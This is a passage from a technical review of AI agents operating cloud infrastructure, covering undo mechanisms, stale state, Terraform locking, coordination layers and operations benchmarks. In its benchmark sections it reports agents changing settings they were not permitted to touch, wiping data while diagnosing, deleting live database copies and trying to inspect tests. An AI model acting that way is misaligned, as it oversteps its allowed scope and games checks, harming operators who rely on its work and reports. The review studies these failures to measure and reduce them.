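Chen and colleagues tested STRATUS with GPT-4o, a model from 2024, on 13 repair problems in AIOpsLab. It solved 9, compared with 6 for the best other agent. It solved only 2 when limited to one attempt per problem, and 3 with repeated attempts but no undo, so most of the gain came from restarting from the original state. The sample is small, but the gap between 3 and 9 is large. STRATUS was also slower, averaging about 14 minutes, compared with under 4 for the best other agent.

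On ITBench, another set of simulated faults, STRATUS solved 9 of 18 problems, while the benchmark's own agent solved about 9 per cent. This is much weaker evidence. In eight problems, restarting the affected program removed the fault because the benchmark didn't recognise the restarted copy, so it didn't break it again. Chen and colleagues point out that restarting might not fix lasting faults such as a wrong setting.

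The guarantee that STRATUS never leaves a system worse off holds only if every undo is exact. That assumption is often reasonable for settings on Kubernetes objects, but reversing a command doesn't necessarily bring back lost data, just as recreating a database from its configuration doesn't restore its contents. The paper acknowledges that perfect undo remains difficult for an application's own state and for its effects on other systems. The severity measure, μ, doesn't count lost data either. If an agent emptied a table that no alert covers, μ would stay the same and STRATUS would keep the change, unless its rules had blocked the command. Customers would also notice the failed attempts, even though the undo removes them from the state that the other agents see.

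*POLAR* (2026) argues that people can audit a rollback in STRATUS only after the agent has acted, and proposes working out the reverse steps beforehand. *CoAgent* (2026) builds the undo into each tool. Before a tool runs, the system saves whatever a reversal would need, such as a dump of a database the agent is about to drop, since the data can't be reconstructed afterwards. It holds back actions that can't be reversed, such as sending an email, until agents whose work takes precedence have finished. CoAgent deletes the saved copies once the agent's session commits its changes, so undoing a mistake found the next morning still requires an ordinary backup.

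## Infrastructure that changes while the agent is working

An agent's information can go stale, meaning that it was correct when the agent checked it but is wrong by the time the agent acts. Suppose an agent finds at 2 p.m. that no customer uses a test server, and asks for permission to delete it. At 2:30 a colleague moves a customer onto the server, and at 3 p.m. the approval arrives. If the agent then deletes the server, it causes an outage even though it checked properly.

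*CoAgent* argues that language models are prone to acting on outdated readings because a value returned by a tool stays unchanged in the model's context, and the model treats it as current until the agent reads it again or another program sends an update. *Position* (2026), a paper on multi-agent systems, adds that models reason slowly, so other agents have more time to change something between a reading and the action based on it.

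Staleness differs from both drift and conflict. If a colleague resizes a server through Terraform and updates the configuration, there is no drift, but an agent that checked the server before the change has stale information. In a conflict, two actors have incompatible aims. One agent may try to delete a server that another is trying to keep, even if both have current information.

*CoAgent* gives a measured example of staleness without conflict. A faulty update on a live Kubernetes cluster had given three services the wrong software image, and a repair agent had to find and fix every affected service. Another agent had to prepare a canary for geo, one of the three services. A canary is a spare copy that later takes a small share of live traffic as a test. The canary agent read geo's image 4.5 seconds into the run and built the canary from it at 6.1 seconds. The repair agent had listed the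 services before the canary existed, and it fixed the three on its list at 8.2 seconds.

Both agents reported success, but the canary still had the faulty image. If either agent had finished before the other started, the canary would have ended up with the correct image. The repair agent's final check listed the canary, but the agent judged it outside its task. No alarm would have gone off until customer traffic reached the canary.

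### The gap between a check and an action

Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem, and it is much older than AI agents. In October 2025 it disrupted DynamoDB, an AWS database service, for almost three hours in the Northern Virginia region. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes the ordinary automation that caused it. One program writes plans that determine which network addresses lead to DynamoDB, and three copies of another program apply them. Each copy checked only once, before it started, that its plan was newer than the one in place.

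One copy was running unusually slowly, and while it worked through its list, another copy applied a much newer plan. The slow copy then overwrote that plan with its old one, because its earlier check was "stale by this time". The faster copy's clean-up routine deleted the old plan, which removed every address for the service, and engineers had to repair the system by hand. Repeating the check immediately before each overwrite would have made this much less likely.

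Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, studied the same problem in AI agents. They judged by hand that 56 of 66 simulated tasks in banking, travel and office software left a gap in which a change could invalidate an earlier check. Their most effective remedy was to combine the check and the action in one tool, so the model does no reasoning in between. This cut the average gap from 1.70 seconds to 0.07.

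For the test server, such a tool could be a script that counts the open connections and deletes the server only if there are none. The script would count the connections after the user approves it, instead of an hour before. This works only for conditions that a program can test.

The other remedies did little. Rewriting the user's request to encourage fresh checks reduced exposed plans from 55 to 53, and an automatic detector recognised only 14 per cent of the exposed sequences in the agent's own plans. Lilienthal and Hong also report that all three remedies together reduced the share of exposed runs from 12 to 8 per cent. This is hard to reconcile with 53 exposed plans out of 66, unless those percentages count only the cases the detector recognised.

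An agent could also look again when its information is old, but models seem to be poor at judging when to do this. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2025) compared models' choices with people's on whether an assistant should repeat a lookup or answer from what it already had, given how much time had passed. On a score where guessing gets 50 per cent, the models did about as well as guessing without timestamps, and none reached 65 per cent with them. Newer models may do better, and specific training helped in the study. But a fixed rule, such as always re-reading a resource before deleting it, doesn't depend on the model's sense of time.

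Even a fresh reading helps only if the model acts on it. *STT-Arena* (Hui, Xu and colleagues, 2026) contains 227 simulated tasks in which something changes partway through and makes the original plan unworkable. The best model tested, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 35.39 per cent. Models commonly failed by continuing with the old plan, often repeating the same tool call. They also misread error messages, for instance mistaking a policy restriction for a mistyped parameter. None of the tasks involved infrastructure, and the model is no longer the newest. The tasks also required difficult replanning, so the failures can't be attributed to stale information alone.

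### State locks

Terraform uses a state lock to stop two runs from using the same state file at once. A freeCodeCamp guide for large teams gives an example of what can happen without one. Sarah adds a subnet while Marcus changes a gateway, and both runs start from the same copy of the state. Sarah's run finishes first and records the subnet. Marcus's run then overwrites the state with a version that doesn't include the subnet. The subnet still exists in AWS, but the next plan will include creating it again.

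With a lock, the same two changes go as follows:

1. Sarah's run places a lock on the state file.
2. Marcus's run finds the lock and stops with an error, or keeps trying for a while if he has set a waiting time.
3. Sarah's run reads the state, makes its changes and saves the new state.
4. Her run removes the lock.
5. Marcus runs Terraform again, and it reads a state file that includes the subnet.

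According to HashiCorp's *State Locking*, Terraform automatically locks the state for every operation that could write to it, if the storage supports locking. On some storage, such as S3, locking is optional and someone must enable it first. An operator can skip the lock with `-lock=false`, but HashiCorp advises against this.

If someone kills a Terraform run partway through, its lock can stay behind and block later runs. The command `terraform force-unlock` removes the lock, using an identifier that Terraform prints in the error message. The identifier ensures that an agent removes the intended lock, but it doesn't show whether the run that placed it has ended. The command does not modify the infrastructure, as HashiCorp's *terraform force-unlock command* states, but if the other run is still active, two runs can then write to the same state.

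freeCodeCamp advises checking the history of automated runs before removing a lock, which an agent can do. The guide is too optimistic about the next step, though. In its example, a killed run has created three firewall rules without saving them to the state, and it claims that the next run will find them and not create them again. But Terraform doesn't look for resources without a binding, as the guide's own example of the lost subnet shows. An agent should compare the killed run's log with the state file and import whatever is missing.

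A Terraform state lock protects one state file, not the live infrastructure. It doesn't stop a colleague from making changes in the web console, or a second Terraform project, which has its own state file and lock. freeCodeCamp describes a networking team and a payments team managing the same security group. The payments team adds a rule to let a new service reach its database, and that night the networking team's automated run removes it. Both runs report success, and both could have held their locks correctly.

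The lock also lasts for only one run. If an agent saves a plan and waits an hour for approval, the state is unlocked during that hour, and Terraform's check for stale plans won't catch a change made only to the live infrastructure.

### Two agents and one virtual machine

Li and colleagues describe a conflict in which agent A tries to delete a virtual machine permanently while agent B tries to replace it by deleting it and creating a new one. The outcome depends on whose deletion reaches the provider first. A state lock would not settle this conflict if the agents worked outside Terraform.

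| | B's deletion arrives first | A's deletion arrives first |
|---|---|---|
| Start | B deletes the machine | A deletes the machine |
| Next | A's deletion fails because the machine is gone | B's deletion fails because the machine is gone |
| Then | B creates the replacement | B sees that the machine is gone and creates the replacement |
| End | A retries and deletes the replacement | A has already finished |
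| Result | No machine, although B wanted one | A machine, although A wanted none |

In both cases, the agent whose first deletion failed determines the outcome because it acts last. Retries matter as much as the starting order. If A had treated "not found" as success and stopped, B's replacement would have survived in both cases. So a retry rule that may have been written to handle network faults can decide whether the company still has a machine.

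Azure identifies a virtual machine by its name within a resource group, so A's repeated request can reach a replacement with the same name. AWS gives each new server a new identifier, so the same request would not reach the replacement unless the agent looked the server up by name again.

Neither agent can tell from the provider's error what happened, so A can't learn from it that B is replacing the machine. Li and colleagues point out that a failed request could mean stale information, a hidden dependency, an exhausted quota or another operation in progress. Reading the cloud again before the retry wouldn't help much either. A would correctly see that the machine is running, but would still delete it because it has no information about why the machine is there.

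### CloudWeaver

Li and colleagues are building CloudWeaver to supply this information and coordinate the requests. It is a layer between the provider's API and everyone who uses it. It keeps a global graph of the company's resources and the relations between them, such as which machine is in which subnet. The graph also records each resource's owner, its current status, and who changed it and why. Each agent session can view only its own resources and any that others have explicitly shared with it.

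When an agent sends a request, CloudWeaver works out what the request would change, checks this against the session's view, and then identifies the locks the request needs. Immediately before sending the request to the provider, it checks again, this time against the current global graph. No model reasoning happens between this check and the request, so the gap is short.

To create a virtual machine, CloudWeaver takes an exclusive lock on the new machine and its network card, and a weaker "intention" lock on the subnet, network and region that contain them. Several sessions can hold intention locks on the same subnet, so they can create machines there at the same time. Deleting the subnet requires an exclusive lock on it, which CloudWeaver doesn't grant while any session is still creating a machine there.

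CloudWeaver uses reservations for limited capacity. Suppose a subnet has three free addresses and two agents each request two. Each agent would find enough room if it checked alone. CloudWeaver reserves two addresses for one request and can then detect that the other no longer fits.

CloudWeaver rejects, queues or later retries a request it can't admit, depending on the company's policy. It also reports which resource is in dispute and the purpose of the blocking operation. In the virtual machine example, A could learn that B is replacing the machine and then wait, give up or ask a person. Someone still has to decide whether the company should keep the machine.

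The design may not fully handle this example. CloudWeaver derives each transaction from one request, but B's replacement needs two. Li and colleagues don't explain what would protect B's plan between the end of the deletion and the request for the new machine, or after the new machine is ready. The recorded purpose might warn A at either point, if A's view includes it and A pays attention.

### The Azure test

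The researchers tested CloudWeaver on six Azure operations from three sessions. Session A created a resource group (a container for related resources) and a virtual network. Session C created a separate group and network. Sessions A and B then each added a subnet to A's network. The researchers compared CloudWeaver with running the operations one at a time and with running them in parallel as soon as their dependencies allowed.

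| Method | Time | Operations completed |
|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 33.03 s | 6 of 6 |
| In parallel | 18.33 s | 5 of 6 |
| CloudWeaver | 25.55 s | 6 of 6 |

In the parallel run, Azure rejected one of the subnets because it was still adding the other to the same network. CloudWeaver sent the two subnet requests one after the other and let session C's work overlap with the rest. This took 22.6 per cent less time than running everything in series.

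This very small test consists of one sequence of six creations, and Li and colleagues report a single timing for each method. The sequence contains no deletions, no shortage of capacity, no incompatible aims and no changes from outside, so it doesn't include the virtual machine conflict that motivates the paper. The failure CloudWeaver prevented was also harmless. A program that waited a few seconds and repeated the rejected request would probably have created the missing subnet, and the paper doesn't compare CloudWeaver with such a program.

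Li and colleagues also used formal methods to prove that the coordination protocol cannot deadlock, meaning that sessions can't wait for each other forever. The proof doesn't show that CloudWeaver's rules about Azure are correct. People have to write such rules for each provider, and a missing rule could let two incompatible operations through.

### Notifications instead of locks

Holding locks for longer would protect more of an agent's work, but *CoAgent* shows how much this can slow the work down. The paper pairs each of ten tasks from existing tests with a second task that would interfere with it, and runs each pair ten times. With no coordination, two agents working at once produced a correct result in only 13 per cent of trials. Because the pairs were chosen to interfere, this figure doesn't measure how often agents collide in ordinary work.

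When each agent held its locks until it finished its task, the agents deadlocked an average of 0.81 times per trial and finished barely faster than agents that took turns. When agents worked freely and restarted after a conflict, they were slower than agents that took turns and used 1.83 times as many tokens (the units of text that models process and customers pay for).

CoAgent instead ranks the agents by priority at the start. If an agent changes something that a lower-priority agent has already read, CoAgent notifies the lower-priority agent, which decides whether the change matters and repairs only the affected work. In the canary example, CoAgent notified the canary agent when the repair agent fixed geo, and the canary agent changed one field. The agents finished 1.4 times as fast as they did when taking turns, but about 5 per cent of trials failed because an agent misjudged a notification.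 The tests used one inexpensive model and only two agents at a time.

A simpler method is to check an agent's earlier readings when it tries to write. *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (2026) describes a system for shared code that rejects an edit if the file, or another file the agent relied on, has changed since the agent read it. The system returns the current version so the agent can try again. In the canary example, this kind of check would have accepted the canary, because geo still had the faulty image at 6.1 seconds. It could have caught the problem at 8.2 seconds only if it had treated the repair agent's list of services as something that agent relied on.

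### Changes made around the coordinating layer

The main objection to CloudWeaver is that it can coordinate only the requests that pass through it. An engineer may use the web console during an outage, the cloud may add servers automatically, and an agent with its own credential can call the API directly. CloudWeaver updates its graph from the provider to pick up these changes, but until it does, the graph is stale and CloudWeaver could approve a deletion based on what was true ten minutes earlier.

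Complete coverage is hard to achieve even in a test. *S-Bus* (2026) presents a system that infers from network traffic what each agent has read. According to *CoAgent*, the system could not detect 74 per cent of the reads in one *S-Bus* coding test. In another *S-Bus* test, four agents wrote to the same entry without coordination and silently overwrote each other's work in all 20 trials.

CoAgent avoids the problem by assuming that every action goes through a registered tool that declares what it reads and writes. It doesn't allow shell commands, because it can't tell in advance what they will read or write. A separate agent builds new tools when the working agents need them. This restriction needn't make agents less capable. On 71 cloud repair and diagnosis tasks, agents with these tools succeeded in 63, compared with 45 for agents with a plain shell. The researchers attribute the difference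 mainly to the tools, which pointed the agents towards likely faults.

A company could prevent most changes made outside the coordinating layer by giving the provider's credentials only to that layer. But engineers would still need separate access in case the layer fails, and any changes they made with it would make the graph wrong during an emergency. The layer would then have to reread the affected resources before allowing more changes. The audit log could help it find them, though entries would appear some minutes late.

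Some providers can do part of the checking themselves, which also covers changes made from the console. A deletion request to Kubernetes can include the unique identifier of the object the agent intends to delete. If someone has since replaced that object with another of the same name, Kubernetes rejects the request. A condition like this would have prevented A's retry from deleting B's replacement. But many cloud operations don't accept such conditions, and a condition can refer only to what the provider records. Such a condition would not have saved the test server at 3 p.m., because it was the same server the agent had checked an hour earlier.

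## Ways to give an agent an operator's knowledge

An agent can learn about infrastructure by querying it, by reading what people have written about it, or by looking up a resource in a catalogue that records its owner and purpose. One query to AWS would have shown the agent at DataTalks.Club that the course database was already running. But an agent could not have learned from AWS that a customer had come to rely on `test-7`, because only the customer and a salesperson knew.

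| | Tool server | Written context | Resource catalogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions it answers well | What exists, with what settings, and what a plan would change | What an environment is for, and what nobody may touch | Who owns a resource, what it is for, and which environment it belongs to |
| How it goes out of date | The answer ages in the agent's context | The system changes and the text doesn't | A resource gains new users, or somebody replaces it |
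| Who maintains it | The vendor, plus whoever manages the credentials | Whoever wrote the text, if anyone | The owner of each resource |
| If the agent doesn't consult it | It relies on the configuration or a guess | It breaks a rule it hasn't read | It treats somebody's resource as unclaimed |

### Tool servers

A tool server is a program that offers an agent a fixed list of operations, usually through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting language models to outside tools. The agent picks an operation and fills in the details, and the server sends the request.

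HashiCorp's *Terraform MCP server reference* lists tools for reading workspaces, their tags, the teams in an organisation and the machine-readable version of a plan. In HashiCorp's hosted service, a workspace has its own state, settings and permissions. For each stored version of a state file, the server returns the serial number and creation time, so an agent can see how old the record is. Another tool lists what the agent's own token allows.

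These tools work only with HashiCorp's hosted service and with Terraform Enterprise, which companies run themselves, so they would not have found Grigorev's state file on his old computer. They also read Terraform's records, which leave out unmanaged resources. AWS, Microsoft and Google publish tool servers that can query the live infrastructure in their own clouds, but like an account scan, these can miss resources if the region is wrong or the permissions are too narrow.

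By default, HashiCorp's server lets an agent with a suitable token start a run, change a workspace's settings and edit its variables. Applying a run, deleting a workspace and forcing a lock open all require an operator to set `ENABLE_TF_OPERATIONS` to true. If the workspace applies successful plans automatically, though, starting a run could presumably change production. An operator who wants only queries can start the server with the `--tools` option, list the individual tools that read data, and supply a token that cannot write.

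Other servers mix reading and writing more freely. tfmcp, a third-party server for Terraform, includes the tool that shows the current state in the same set of 82 tools as the ones that apply and destroy. If it finds no Terraform project in its default folder, it creates a sample project there. An agent could then get an answer about the sample project instead of the company's infrastructure.

Railway's server lets the user choose which workspaces and projects the agent may reach, and it uses short-lived tokens that don't stay on disk. Abdelwahab writes that because the tools are predefined, "it's not possible for an agent to go rogue". This vendor's claim can hold only for requests that go through the server. The agent at PocketOS could have called the API directly even with a tool server installed. A project can also contain both staging and production, so choosing a project doesn't separate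 them.

Even a query can do damage. *InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 combinations of agent program and model on 12 infrastructure tasks. One task was to recover a small database from its log of recent changes, but opening the database to inspect it could trigger routine housekeeping that discarded the log. This kind of destructive diagnosis occurred in 13 of the 18 combinations. An agent should therefore copy damaged data before examining it.

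### Instruction files, runbooks and skills

An instruction file is text that an agent loads at the start of every session. A runbook is a written procedure for a particular job, such as switching to a standby database. A skill is a package of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that the agent opens when a task seems to need it. Railway's skills, for example, explain what an environment is, what to check before deploying, and which command to use for each task.

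The most useful lines in an instruction file contain facts that no API returns:

```
The AWS account ending in 4471 is production. Read only.
The bucket "invoices-old" holds the only copy of the 2019-2023
invoices. Finance needs them until 2030. Ask finance first.
```

Studies of coding agents give some reason to keep such files short. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026) compared four agents with and without instruction files and found that the files raised the cost and the number of steps but had no statistically significant effect on success. Agents generally followed explicit instructions, but the files did not work as overviews of the code. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) also detected no gain in correctness on three Python projects, though its sample was too small to rule out a gain of less than 10 to 15 percentage points.

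An overview of a program adds little because an agent can learn how the program is organised by reading the code. But the code doesn't record facts such as finance needing a storage bucket until 2030. The results are therefore less discouraging for infrastructure than they look, though this is an inference, since both studies used programming tasks.

Instructions also lose their effect over time. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026), which reviews this research, cites a finding that agents follow instructions less closely as a session goes on. A rule against `terraform destroy` may therefore have the least influence late in a long session, when the agent's context is full of errors from a failing clean-up. The review also cites a study of rule files in which 74 per cent of the directives gave no reason. Without a reason, nobody can tell whether "don't touch server 12" still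 applies after a team replaces server 12.

Another weakness of runbooks is that people write them for colleagues. *Separation of Skilling Context for Standard Operating Procedure-based Agents* (2026) points out that such procedures often contain unstated assumptions. GitLab's instructions for its copying tool contained such assumptions in 2017.

Alibaba Cloud tests its skills before releasing them. *Are Production Cloud Skills Adequately Tested?* (Si, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how reviewers list every operation a skill prescribes and calculate the share that at least one test exercises. Of 157 skills, 57 fell below the required 80 per cent at their first assessment. A skill for deploying a website might tell the agent to reuse a network if one exists, create one if not, and clean up after a failure. A successful test that starts with a network in place exercises only the first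 branch, so the clean-up, which deletes resources, goes untested. This share doesn't measure how often agents with these skills change the wrong resource, a risk that Si and colleagues mention.

An agent may also never open the skill. In *Mining Agent Skills from Production Traces* (2026), agents ran each task several times and read a workflow skill in every run for only 28 to 47 per cent of the investment-banking and law tasks, compared with 62 to 88 per cent of the management-consulting tasks. If infrastructure agents are similar, a team shouldn't put its only warning about production in a skill.

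One remedy is to have ordinary software choose the agent's instructions. *A Self-Defining Operator for Distributed Applications* (Li, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent system that, after resolving an incident, writes a playbook and a small program to recognise similar faults. The programs run continuously, and when one detects a fault, it gives the agent the matching playbook. The system also keeps a summary of the application's parts and dependencies, which it updates as the code changes. Across 11 applications, this accumulated knowledge cut the time to resolve recurring faults by 52 per cent. This is good evidence that written knowledge can make operations faster, at least when the same faults return, but it doesn't show whether the agents caused less damage.

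### Resource catalogues

A catalogue holds some of the same knowledge in a form that a program can look up by identifier. This is an invented entry for a database:

```yaml
resource: arn:aws:rds:us-east-2:111122224471:db:orders
environment: production
owner: payments team
purpose: customer orders since 2019
used_by: [shop, refunds]
last_confirmed: 2026-09-14
```

The long string is an Amazon Resource Name (ARN), AWS's full identifier, which includes the region and the account number. An agent can start from the ARN to find out whom to ask before it changes the database.

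Companies already use catalogues such as Backstage, an open-source tool from Spotify, to help engineers find each other's software. A Backstage entry for a software component names its owner and its stage, such as "experimental" or "production". But an entry for a website doesn't necessarily cover every database and load balancer behind it, and an agent that deletes cloud resources needs entries for those too.

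Software can keep part of a catalogue accurate by comparing it each night with an account scan to find resources without an entry and entries whose resource no longer exists. This comparison won't show that a customer has started to use a test server, so the owner has to confirm each resource's purpose from time to time. Recording the confirmation date lets an agent treat an entry confirmed last month differently from one that nobody has checked for three years.

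Owners have little reason to document their resources, since other people get most of the benefit. A company can require an owner and an environment when someone creates a resource, but people in a hurry will enter whatever the form accepts. CloudWeaver reduces the work by recording the owner and reason for each request that passes through it.

An agent should treat a resource missing from the catalogue as "unknown", not "unused". Otherwise, an incomplete catalogue could be more dangerous than none, because the agent would have a reason to delete whatever people had forgotten to register.

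### A check before each change

Suppose a company asks an agent to delete unused load balancers. A load balancer spreads incoming requests across several servers. One of the company's load balancers, `partner-api`, costs about $20 a month, has handled no requests for 90 days and has no servers behind it, so deleting it looks like an easy way to save money.

| Step | Where the agent looks | What it finds |
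|---|---|---|
| Identify the resource | AWS's list for each region | Two load balancers called `partner-api`; the idle one is in Oregon |
| Find the record that claims it | Every state file | A binding in the payments team's state |
| Establish environment and owner | Tags, workspace, catalogue | A "staging" tag, but a production workspace; the payments team owns it |
| List what depends on it | Connections, DNS, firewall rules | Connections last January from outside the company |
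| Establish how to undo the change | Configuration and provider documentation | Terraform can rebuild it, but at a new address |
| Observe again | The same sources, just before acting | Nothing has changed since the approval |

AWS requires load balancer names to be unique only within one account and region. If the agent used the name in a command with the wrong region set, it could delete the busy load balancer in Ohio. The agent should use the full ARN from the first step.

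The binding shows who manages the load balancer and how to delete it properly. If the agent deleted it with AWS's command line tool, the payments team's next apply would recreate it, so the deletion has to start with an edit to that team's configuration.

The tag and the workspace indicate different environments. Somebody may have copied the tag from another resource, or the team may keep a staging load balancer in its production workspace. Until the agent knows which is true, it should treat the load balancer as production.

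The 90 days without requests are weaker evidence of disuse than they seem. AWS counts a request to this type of load balancer only if the load balancer could choose a server for it. With no servers behind the load balancer, the count stays at zero even if a customer calls every minute and gets an error each time. The agent should look at the number of new connections instead. That is also zero for the past 90 days, but AWS keeps hourly figures for about 15 months, and these show several hundred connections over two days in January. The firewall rules allow traffic from only one range of addresses, which doesn't belong to the company.

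At this point the agent should stop and ask. An outside organisation has used the load balancer and may expect to use it again, and no query can show that organisation's plans. The agent should ask the payments team, because the person who requested the clean-up may not know. The question should require knowledge to answer, such as "Who connected to `partner-api` in Oregon on 4 and 5 January, and will they do so again?" A busy engineer could say yes to "OK to delete?" without checking. Waiting a week for the reply costs about $5.

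If the team replies that a bank collects its annual statements through the load balancer, it is production and stays. The agent can propose a correction to the tag and record the load balancer's purpose in the catalogue, so the next clean-up doesn't rely on the same misleading signs.

Suppose the team replies that the bank left in the spring, and approves the deletion. A load balancer holds no customer data, and Terraform could rebuild it within minutes. But AWS generates part of the address, so the rebuilt load balancer would have a new one, and any program still using the old address would fail. The agent could first remove the listener, the part that accepts connections, which keeps the address and is quick to reverse. A week without complaints would prove little, since the bank connected only in January, so the team's answer is much better evidence.

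The approval may come two days after the agent asks, so the agent should read the load balancer again by its ARN just before deleting it. If someone has put a server behind it since the agent asked, the approval no longer applies and the agent has to ask again. Otherwise, the agent can apply a saved plan from the payments team's configuration if the plan deletes only the load balancer and its leftover parts.

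The whole check would take perhaps a dozen queries. This is too much for every edit to a tag, but not for a deletion.

### What the operations benchmarks measure

*SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 90 faults in live applications on Kubernetes, each of which an agent has to explain and repair. In half of the runs, the benchmark adds short, unrelated disturbances, such as another program restarting. Each agent attempted every problem three times with these disturbances and three times without.

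Two of the agents used the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. STRATUS, the repair system with an undo agent, has purpose-built tools for performance figures and service dependency maps. Claude Code had no such tools and wrote its own queries. The table gives success rates in per cent.

| Result | STRATUS | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Repaired, no disturbances | 78.5 | 75.6 |
| Repaired, with disturbances | 61.1 | 76.3 |
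| Explained and repaired, no disturbances | 54.8 | 60.7 |
| Explained and repaired, with disturbances | 39.6 | 53.7 |

The purpose-built tools did not give STRATUS a clear advantage over Claude Code, though they may have saved money, since Claude Code used 1.8 times as many tokens. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the tools, because STRATUS also benefits from its undo agent. Replacing STRATUS's model with the weaker Kimi K2.5 halved the share of faults it both explained and repaired without disturbances, from 54.8 to 27.4 per cent. CoAgent's tools, which pointed agents towards likely faults, did help, so a tool's output seems to matter more than whether it was built for the job.

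The early Azure experiments by Yang and colleagues also included five monitoring tasks, such as finding a machine's address or the size of its disks. The web console agent succeeded in all attempts, the command-line agent in 80 per cent and the infrastructure-as-code agent in 40 per cent. Finding disk details took one step at the command line and eight through infrastructure as code. These percentages are as dated as the study's other results, but Terraform is still awkward for checking what a machine is doing.

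Agents in SREGym ran about 19 to 28 read-only commands before their first change, so their failures did not come from too little investigation. They tended to treat the first plausible abnormality as the cause, and in several cases they found evidence of the real cause and dismissed it. A check with fixed questions might help because it makes the agent look for facts that could contradict its first explanation.

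Agents repaired 68 to 89 per cent of the faults they had explained correctly and 22 to 62 per cent of the others. Some faults are probably easier both to explain and to repair, so the gap probably overstates the benefit of understanding. The second range is also a warning that agents can often make a symptom disappear without knowing its cause.

SREGym counts a repair as successful if the fault is gone and the system is healthy. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) reports that ITBench, which Chen and colleagues used to test STRATUS, accepts a repair when the alert clears. The paper also lists both benchmarks as not checking for collateral damage. An agent could therefore pass either benchmark after deleting something that the benchmark doesn't monitor.

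Incident-Arena does check. Its 20 tasks use realistic business applications, and a repair must restore service, survive a restart, leave protected data intact and stay within the permitted changes. The best configuration, GPT-6 Astra at a high reasoning setting, passed about 65 per cent of its runs. In 448 of 1,948 failures, or 23 per cent, the agent changed a setting that the task didn't permit. Where the researchers could identify the setting, about three in five of these changes were in a different part of the system from the fault. (The paper's totals don't quite agree. Its failures leave 1,052 successes in 3,000 runs, while its table of models implies about 1,140.)

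Making further changes did not generally help. Of the runs in which an agent had made every correct change, 70 per cent of those with no further changes passed, compared with 53 per cent of those with further changes. Agents may have had more reason to continue in difficult runs, but some clearly undid their own repairs, for example by raising a limit they had already set correctly.

InfraBench evaluates both the results of agents' work and the commands they ran. Checks for restored function passed 91.5 per cent of the time, but checks for cleanup passed only 38.9 per cent. All the cleanup checks came from two tasks. A language model reviewed the commands for dangerous actions. Of the 16,511 commands, 27 have a confirmed flag. Of those 27, 22 were attempts to inspect the test and three were destructive, including the deletion of live database copies. Gao and colleagues caution that the review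 was incomplete, so the low count doesn't show that the other commands were safe.

The largest gap between people and software comes from DBA-Bench, a set of database repair scenarios. Fu and colleagues cite its finding that human administrators safely repaired 93.4 per cent of them, compared with 17.9 per cent for the best automated system.

These three benchmarks measure harm, but none shows that better knowledge of owners and environments prevents it. A direct test would give the same agent the same clean-up task with and without a catalogue. Some resources that look idle would have hidden users, and the researchers would count how many of these the agent deleted. They would also count how many unused resources it left alone or asked about unnecessarily, because otherwise an agent that deleted nothing would get a perfect score.
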